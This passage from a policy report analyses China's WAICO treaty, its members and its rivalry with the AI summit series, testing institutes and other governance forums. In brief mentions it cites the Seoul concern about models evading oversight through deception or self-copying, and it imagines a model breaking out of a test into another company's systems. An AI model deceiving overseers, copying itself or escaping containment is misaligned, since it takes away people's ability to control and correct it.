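- **Supporting the UN:** helping to carry out the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation, and the UN's development goals.

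Matching supply with demand is the most unusual of these for an international organisation. If a health ministry wanted software to read X-rays, WAICO could introduce it to companies that make such software. This would help a ministry with few technical staff, but it would also make WAICO something like a sales channel, and the choice of companies would matter a great deal.

SESEC links to a copy of the agreement, but its account does not cover voting, funding or the conditions for entry into force. These clauses will strongly affect how much control China has over the organisation. If the Council decides by consensus, a small country such as Lesotho could block a Chinese proposal. If votes depend on financial contributions, China could probably outvote all the other members combined. Even with equal voting, a host that paid most of the budget would have a lot of influence over which projects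 went ahead. The entry-into-force clause determines how many countries must complete their domestic procedures before the treaty binds anyone.

### Who joined

The table lists the 37 members that SESEC names, using SESEC's regional groups. Russia is under Asia, and the most populous countries come first.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (16) | China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, Myanmar, Uzbekistan, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, Cambodia, Tajikistan, Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Oman | Vietnam, Iran, Brunei |
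| Africa (13) | Ethiopia, South Africa, Kenya, Algeria, Mozambique, Cameroon, Zambia, Senegal, Congo (Brazzaville), Lesotho | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua | Dominica |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

A Chinese science exchange centre, cited by SESEC, estimated that these countries have nearly half of the world's land and people. The population estimate is generous, since their share is about 40 per cent by ordinary population figures. China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of these countries' combined population.

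Only three of the 37 members, Brunei, Oman and Russia, were high-income countries in the World Bank's 2025 grouping. Most of the others were middle-income, from Malaysia and Kazakhstan to Kenya and Laos, while Mozambique, Sudan and Togo were low-income. Their needs will differ a lot. Malaysia already hosts large data centres, but a low-income member may first need reliable electricity.

WAICO includes both autocracies and democracies. Several members, such as Russia, Iran and Cuba, have long-running disputes with Washington. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa, which all joined at the first ceremony, are democracies that trade heavily with China and usually avoid taking sides between the great powers.

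None of the 37 signatories belongs to the European Union or the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Japan, South Korea and the smaller Western democracies are therefore absent, along with the major ones. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates did not sign, although they belong to BRICS with China. Thailand did not sign either, even though its prime minister spoke at the opening the day after the signing.

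Ten of WAICO's first 29 signatories were African, although participants in a private discussion on 23 July, which Tanner and colleagues summarised, said that it had few African participants. They also said that the launch was more an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments. The second criticism has more support, because the published summaries describe no obligation for members to provide a specific amount of money, training or computing power.

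### Kazakhstan and Pax Silica

Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement about three weeks after it joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. The US State Department coordinates Pax Silica and launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Tanner and colleagues report that ten partners joined at its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Of the ten, which included Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and the European Union, only Kazakhstan went on to sign the WAICO agreement.

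President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev was nonetheless enthusiastic in Shanghai. He said that WAICO could become a leading institution for shaping AI worldwide, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Caixin Global reports that he offered to host WAICO's Central Asian office and proposed a "digital bridge" with China under the Belt and Road Initiative. He also said that AI governance should cover everything from semiconductors to ethics and move beyond zero-sum competition.

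Kazakhstan's choice makes sense because the country borders both China and Russia but also wants Western investment. Pax Silica could bring customers for its minerals, while WAICO offers training, technology and perhaps a regional headquarters. There is no obvious legal conflict between a non-binding declaration on supply chains and a treaty on cooperation, but a practical conflict could arise later, for example if Washington made access to advanced chips depend on keeping Chinese companies out of a data centre.

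Participants in the July discussion questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public roadmap, and thought its funding too small for its ambitions. The State Department expected to make three awards of between 1 million and 50 million dollars each, starting with a system to speed up shipments through Panama's ports. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many Pax Silica signatories also wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. A government with such doubts has good reason to join a Chinese organisation as well. Participants in the discussion also worried that the two projects together would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two camps.

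### A rival institution or a useful addition?

The first argument for seeing WAICO as a rival to Western and UN institutions is that its members may come to depend on Chinese technology. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, so a member that asks WAICO for a supplier will probably end up with a Chinese one. The member's staff will then learn Chinese tools and build their records around them, and changing supplier will get more expensive each year. When the government later needs a technical standard or a safety test, the Chinese version will be the cheapest choice because the government's systems already meet it, and Beijing would not have to force anyone to adopt it.

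Those choices could then have effects outside WAICO. International standards bodies generally give each country one vote, so 38 governments with similar systems could all vote for the same Chinese proposal. Graylin and colleagues describe the view that China wants to establish standards and dependencies before the UN process produces anything binding. On this view, the absence of major Western democracies is deliberate. China has also promised to make it easier to export restricted AI technology to members, which gives governments a commercial reason to join whatever they think of WAICO's principles.

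Kendra Schaefer, writing in DigiChina, largely agrees about China's aims. She describes WAICO as a way to move the Global South onto Chinese AI technology and as a deliberate counterweight to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental forum linked to the OECD. SESEC makes the same comparison. But Brazil, Senegal and Serbia had joined GPAI before they signed up to WAICO, so at least these three governments didn't think they had to choose between the two.

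The argument that WAICO complements the UN rests on what poorer countries have asked for. In the consultations before the UN's Geneva dialogue on AI in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked in his Shanghai speech for practical results, including wider access to advanced models and computing power. WAICO's programme of training, technology and services closely matches those requests.

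It also closely matches the UN fund for AI that António Guterres has proposed. That fund would support skills, data and affordable computing, but it did not yet exist in the summer of 2026. A country that needs trained engineers soon would gain from two possible sources of help. Dependence on China is not inevitable either. If WAICO relies on open-weight models, a government with its own computers could keep using a Chinese model after a quarrel with Beijing, or replace it with a Brazilian or American one.

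Alvin Wang Graylin concludes that China intends WAICO to be a rival, but that its actual work is complementary. He therefore recommends that Western governments engage with WAICO rather than boycott it. They could become observers, send specialists to work on standards for testing AI, and try to make WAICO's programmes compatible with the UN fund. He argues that ignoring WAICO would leave AI capacity-building in the Global South to China just as the UN has recognised the importance of that work.

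Graylin's advice is sensible, but his distinction between intent and substance may not last. A course for Tanzanian civil servants can teach useful skills and also train them to buy Huawei's products, so it would support both views. The programmes' details will matter more than their titles. It would be reassuring if the courses covered models from several countries and if Indian or European companies could use the matching service on equal terms. He also acknowledges the sceptics' argument that WAICO gives Chinese standard-setting "multilateral cover". Western observers would add to that cover unless they got some influence in return.

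Schaefer doubts that WAICO will achieve much of either kind, noting that China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance organisations have not been particularly successful. She gives no examples, but the World Internet Conference may be one. Like WAIC, it began as an annual Chinese event, and it became an international organisation in 2022. Its members are mainly companies, institutions and individuals, and it has had little visible effect on how other countries govern the internet. WAICO is already more substantial because it has a treaty between states.

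The eight countries that joined at the end of July only partly meet her demand for a broader range of signatories. Vietnam and Tanzania are large developing countries, and Georgia has applied to join the European Union, but none of the eight is a major AI power or a close American ally. China has attracted such allies before. Despite American objections, Britain, France and Germany became founding members of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China proposed in 2013. They expected contracts and a say in a well-funded bank, and it is not yet clear that WAICO can offer anything comparable.

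China's open models are another reason to expect little from WAICO. Participants in the July discussion suggested that China had built more AI capacity abroad by releasing these models than through diplomatic commitments. Anyone can download them without joining an organisation, so WAICO will have to provide something more, such as trained staff, computers or help adapting models to local languages.

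### What WAICO had done by late 2026

Xinhua announced on 17 July that the organisation existed, although no country had yet ratified the agreement. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, in a one-sentence decision by its Standing Committee. The Foreign Ministry stressed that China was the first to ratify. Economic Daily (2026), a state newspaper, presented the speed as a response to fragmented AI governance in which developing countries have too little say. A host country has strong reasons to ratify quickly, so China's speed is weak evidence of the other members' enthusiasm.

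Russia followed within two weeks. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed an order accepting the agreement, Kazakov (2026) reported for the Russian state news site Vesti on 18 November. Acceptance generally has the same legal effect as ratification. Under the order, Russia's foreign ministry must notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China is the treaty's depositary, the party that keeps the official record of who has joined. It is unclear how many other members had completed their own procedures by early December, or whether the treaty had entered into force.

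Little is certain about the organisation itself. After the eight later signings, SESEC reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. On 9 November, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun promised to push ahead with making it operational and to focus on practical cooperation with the Global South.

After the conference, Graylin said to watch over the following 90 days for a first substantive work programme and a request for observer status from any OECD member. Guo's statement mentions neither, though a short answer at a press conference might well leave out early steps. It remains unclear whether WAICO has a secretary-general, a budget or any observers. Chinese agencies have already begun to build WAICO into their policies. TC260's September safety framework and the commerce ministry's October export plans both gave it a role before China had ratified the treaty.

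## Does the conference set norms as the AI summits do?

The AI summits have done more than WAIC to change how leading AI companies behave, although nearly all of that influence comes from the first two, at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. Since then, many more developers have published policies for handling severe risks, and five of the biggest have agreed to let a US government body test models before release. WAIC's texts have become more specific while the summits' have become vaguer, but there is no clear public example of a foreign government or company changing its practice because of a WAIC text.

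A norm here means a shared expectation about how governments or companies should behave, strong enough that anyone who ignores it is expected to explain why. Outsiders can observe four steps in setting one. First, governments or companies agree on a text. Second, named actors commit to it. Third, some body keeps working on the subject after the meeting. Fourth, a law changes, or people do something they would not otherwise have done.

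The last step is the hardest to prove, and the steps don't always come in this order. Several AI companies began publishing policies on severe risks in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The Bletchley summit took place two months later, so the practice didn't start there, though the summit may have helped to spread it.

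### What the four summits produced

| Summit | Who joined the main text | China | United States | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Joined | Joined | To work with governments on safety testing |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Did not join | Joined | To publish safety policies and hold back models that are too dangerous |
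| Paris, February 2025 | 57 countries, plus organisations | Joined | Refused | Nothing new in the statement |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Joined | Joined | To publish data on how people use AI, and to test models in more languages |

The *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, is the best-known result of the first summit. In it, the participants promised to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop policies based on those risks. New Zealand joined almost a year later, so countries evidently thought they could still join after the summit.

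A less famous document, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), had more practical effect. It records that on the second day, leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders test frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. Neither China nor India belonged to this smaller group. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute as its own contribution, and the institute's first task was to prepare to assess the next generation of models.

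That document was a chair's statement, like the one WAIC issued in 2026, so the label is no reason to dismiss the Shanghai statement. But the British host named every government and company that took part and had staff and money ready to begin the work.

Third, the countries at the Bletchley summit agreed to support an independent scientific study of frontier AI's capabilities and risks, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The study became the International AI Safety Report, and Yoshua Bengio presented its interim version at WAIC in 2024.

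Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit were more precise about the dangers. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they said that severe risks could come from models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, or that evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. Governments had signed the Seoul statement, but the next host had other priorities, and the Paris statement nine months later contains no thresholds.

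The companies' promises from Seoul had more effect. On the opening day, the UK government announced that sixteen firms had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a framework explaining how it would assess its models' risks and which risks it would consider intolerable. In extreme cases, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below its own thresholds, according to MLex (2025).

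By March 2025 four more companies had joined, and METR counted twelve that had published a policy. METR's survey the year before had compared only three policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The signatories were expected to publish their policies before the Paris summit in February 2025, which plausibly explains much of the increase.

None of the twelve was Chinese. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no framework when METR compiled it: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI from China, Mistral from France, Inflection AI from the United States, and the Emirati institute. All three Chinese signatories missed the deadline, but so did three from other countries. It is unclear how many of the six have published a framework since.

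The Paris summit moved away from frontier risk. Its participants discussed AI's energy use and started a platform for public-interest AI, whose founding members include France, Germany, India, Kenya and Chile. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety but adds little to that work.

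The American and British governments both declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, but their complaints were nearly opposite. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry. A spokesman for the British prime minister said that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*).

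A year later in New Delhi, the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration. The text was easy to endorse because, in the version that the AI Impact Summit (2026) published, the participants mostly "take note" of voluntary platforms, principles and playbooks. They recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", but the declaration doesn't mention frontier models or testing before release, and it doesn't contain the word "safety".

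Eighty-eight countries and organisations endorsed the declaration at first. The total rose to 91 within days, according to Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The New Delhi text has about three times as many supporters as the Bletchley one but commits them to much less, since a government that only takes note of a voluntary playbook has made no real promise to follow it.

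The companies in New Delhi promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their AI systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and several Indian firms among the participants, but no Chinese company. Both promises are useful. Testing more languages is also a safety measure, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may well answer it in Bengali.

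Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, thought it a good sign that the companies had made any commitments. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI's dangers, was less impressed. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he said delegates in the corridors discussed risks such as loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that the risks never made it into the official outcome.

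### What lasted

The testing institutes have continued under different names since the summits changed subject. In Seoul, the ten countries and the EU that had discussed testing at Bletchley issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which led to an International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

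The British institute (AISI) has replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and its American counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new names suit governments that prefer to talk about security and growth. The technical work has continued, and the network has published guidance on good practice in evaluating models, according to AISI (2026). The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

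The International AI Safety Report, which began at Bletchley, may have influenced law in the United States and China, at least indirectly. In the private discussion of July 2026 that Tanner and colleagues summarised, participants said that the reporting rules in California's AI law, SB 53, drew on the report, and that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law. They did not name the Chinese law, and China had no general AI statute at the time, so they may have meant a draft or a narrower rule.

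### Why "Western" is the wrong label

China and the United States have each joined three of the four main texts from the AI summits, which people often contrast with WAIC as "Western". China did not join the Seoul ministerial statement, and the United States did not join the Paris statement. India joined all four. Two of the four hosts were Asian. Russia, Iran and Cuba endorsed the New Delhi text alongside Israel, Ukraine and the United States.

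The next two hosts won't make the label more accurate. Switzerland will hold the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, and the United Arab Emirates will host the next one in 2028, Swissinfo reports.

The label fits the technical work better. Most members of the testing network are rich democracies with close ties to Washington, though Kenya, Japan, Singapore and South Korea are hardly Western. China has taken part in the large, general agreements but not in the small group where governments compare testing methods. Its absence from that group matters more than its absence from one ministerial statement.

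### The same steps in Shanghai

| | AI summit series | Shanghai conference |
|---|---|---|
| Host | A different country each time | Always Shanghai |
| Text | Governments negotiate it and put their names to it | Chinese hosts issue it, with no list of foreign supporters |
| Commitments | Voluntary promises by governments, and by companies from several countries | Voluntary promises by 22 Chinese companies, and a treaty with 38 founding members |
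| Follow-up | Testing institutes, their network and a scientific report | Chinese agencies and research institutes, with WAICO still taking shape |
| Changed behaviour | More published risk policies and more testing before release | No clear example abroad, and uncertain effects on Chinese companies |
| Business | Large investment announcements, especially in New Delhi | A trade fair every year |
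| Lead subject | Frontier safety until 2024, then access and growth | Development, with more attention to safety since 2025 |

No foreign government is on record as having agreed to the Shanghai conference's 2024 declaration or the texts that followed. Governments have signed the WAICO agreement by name, however, and it is a treaty, which the summit series has never produced. WAICO is mainly about capacity-building, so a member could meet its obligations without asking any AI developer to behave differently.

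A fixed host has some advantages. Li Qiang's 2024 request for an international mechanism led to the WAICO treaty in about two years, with the same city and ministries running the event throughout. The AI summits lack this continuity. Each host has chosen its own title and priorities, from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in New Delhi, and later summits did not carry forward the Seoul thresholds.

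On the other hand, a rotating summit gives more countries a stake in it. India could use the 2026 meeting to promote its own companies and ideas about access to AI, and would have had much less reason to back a yearly event in Britain. No other government can expect to take over WAIC and change its agenda.

China can move quickly because it issues the text itself. The 2026 chair's statement covers AI agents and threats to critical infrastructure, which 91 governments and organisations might have struggled to discuss in any detail. But governments can refuse to sign a negotiated text, which makes their positions clear, as when the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign in Paris. There is no sign that China asked any government to sign the Shanghai Declaration, so nobody can tell which ones would have rejected it.

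The trade fair used to set Shanghai apart from the AI summits, but that is harder to argue since the New Delhi summit. Some policymakers told Nolan that the Indian summit felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. India's electronics minister said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. Having companies attend needn't weaken a summit, though. The Seoul commitments would have meant little without the companies that build frontier models, and the leading American ones have largely stayed away from Shanghai.

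The two forums also now cover much the same topics. Much of the New Delhi Declaration closely resembles a Chinese text, covering affordable access to AI resources, open-source applications, training for officials and respect for national sovereignty. The Shanghai conference has moved some way towards the original Bletchley agenda, with Xi's reference to loss of control and the new duties for frontier developers. By mid-2026 its official text contained more on frontier safety than that of the latest AI summit.

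### One norm through both forums

Pre-deployment testing is a good example because the summit series and the Shanghai texts have both dealt with testing for years. If specialists find before release that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the developer can add safeguards or keep the model private. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer do either.

At Bletchley, ten governments and the EU accepted that outsiders should test such models before release. In Seoul, a larger group of ministers recognised their role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of models that could pose severe risks. The companies there promised to assess risks themselves and to publish how they would do it.

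The practice then grew, mostly through agreements with individual companies. CAISI's predecessor reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and CAISI announced more with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. All five developers had attended the Bletchley session on testing.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out a licensing requirement. The Treasury and two security agencies have the leading roles, but the order doesn't specify what they should test for or whether CAISI's evaluators will use the same access.

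The summits probably deserve only part of the credit for this. They gave governments a common goal and helped create the institutes that could pursue it. But by 2026 American officials had a more immediate reason to examine models early. Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin and colleagues, says that the release of Anthropic's Mythos model and the debate over Fable 5 intensified American questions about how to control frontier releases. The president's deputy had attacked AI regulation in Paris, so the president was more likely to be responding to these events than to a British declaration from 2023.

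The Shanghai texts also call for testing, but none of them assigns it to anyone or identifies whom developers should contact before releasing a model. The 2024 declaration favours testing according to risk, the 2025 plan proposes that countries recognise one another's test results, and the 2026 statement calls for guardrails and safe deployment by leading companies.

China does have mandatory checks before release, but they didn't come from WAIC. Its 2023 rules on generative AI, issued before the Bletchley summit, require security assessments for many services offered to the public. Kristy Loke, in the same collection as Triolo, says they focus on prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive material. The checks are required by law, while those in the United States are voluntary, but they mostly cover what a chatbot might say, so a model could pass and still be good at breaking into computer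 networks.

Chinese testing for dangerous capabilities is also voluntary. The red lines in Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 framework closely resemble what companies had promised at the Seoul summit. Zhipu, one of the original Seoul signatories, delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The company didn't publicly link the delay to either the summit or the Shanghai conference, but the summit is at least as likely to have influenced it.

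### The UN, the US–China talks and the Paris Call

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, created by the General Assembly, has the widest membership of any of these forums. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, brought all 193 member states together with companies, researchers and civil society. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty.

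Participants in the July discussion thought the dialogue gave governments of the Global South their first real chance to shape AI governance. Some also found it abstract. The dialogue has barely begun the four steps, and its current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, which leaves little time to turn speeches into commitments.

The UN's scientific panel is more secure, with a three-year mandate. Its 40 members come from all regions, and Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Its first report found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods for controlling them lagged behind. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they feared politicising the evidence. This may help the panel keep the trust of both Beijing and Washington,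 but it leaves governments to decide how to act on the findings.

China and the United States, the two governments that matter most for frontier AI, also discuss it directly. They held an AI dialogue during their eighth round of trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry called it the first, though this was true only of the trade channel, because officials from the two countries had already held AI talks in May 2024.

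During Xi's state visit to the United States later that month, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

If an American model broke out of a test and into a Chinese company's systems, Washington could use the incident channel to explain quickly that it was an accident and not an attack. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants each side to be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models. But by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain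 Unclear* (2026). It is unclear whether the November round took place.

Researchers at WAIC had discussed common terms and thresholds for AI incidents two months before the agreement, but there is no evidence that the negotiators got the idea from the conference. Rival powers have used hotlines since the Cold War, and officials in either capital could have thought of one for AI independently.

France tried a smaller coalition. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing done "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

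Like the Bletchley session on testing, the Paris Call involves both governments and companies, but fewer governments take part. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Its supporters can reasonably hope that others will join later, as happened with the Seoul commitments. For now, the phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide when a test is needed, much as the Seoul commitments did in 2024.

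### Do the forums compete?

Governments use the AI summits to compete for partners. In Paris, Vance warned that partnering with cheap technology from authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI and urged countries to build their "sovereign AI capability" on American technology. India joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, on the sidelines of that summit. China makes a rival offer to potential partners in Shanghai every July, and since 2026 it has had an organisation to deliver it.

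The competition also affects technical work. China's testing bodies are outside the network that grew out of Bletchley and Seoul, and Beijing has proposed testing platforms of its own. If both projects succeed separately, a developer may have to pass two sets of tests that measure similar dangers in different ways. Participants in the July discussion thought the United States and China might well split over standards for AI agents.

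There is also good evidence that the forums support each other. The Paris statement of February 2025, whose signatories included France, Germany and Japan, listed that year's World AI Conference as one of four events at which to "follow up on our commitments". Five months later Anne Bouverot, the French president's AI envoy, spoke at the opening in Shanghai. The statement doesn't explain what the conference should follow up, so the mention was closer to a courtesy than a mandate, but governments that saw WAIC only as a rival would hardly have agreed to it.

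Of the 37 countries publicly named as WAICO members, 19 had also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a few months earlier, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Russia. Those governments treat WAICO and the declaration as compatible, or at least see no disadvantage in supporting both.

The scientists overlap even more. Bengio leads the report that began at Bletchley, co-chairs the UN panel and has spoken repeatedly at the Shanghai safety forums. CnAISDA debuted at the Paris summit. At a UN-backed AI summit in Geneva in July 2026, CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing resources. Ten days later, members of British and American delegations discussed mutual recognition of standards at CnAISDA's workshop in Shanghai.

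Diplomats compete over whose technology other countries will use, but researchers borrow freely from one another's work on risk. Ideas have mostly moved from the early summits to Shanghai, and examples of ideas about testing that began at WAIC and changed practice elsewhere are much harder to find.

Open-weight models offer an easy way to start sharing results as well as ideas. The British institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory could download the same Chinese model, run the same tests and compare findings without asking a company for confidential access. They wouldn't need a new treaty or declaration, though officials on both sides would probably want a say in which dangerous abilities they tested and how much they published.
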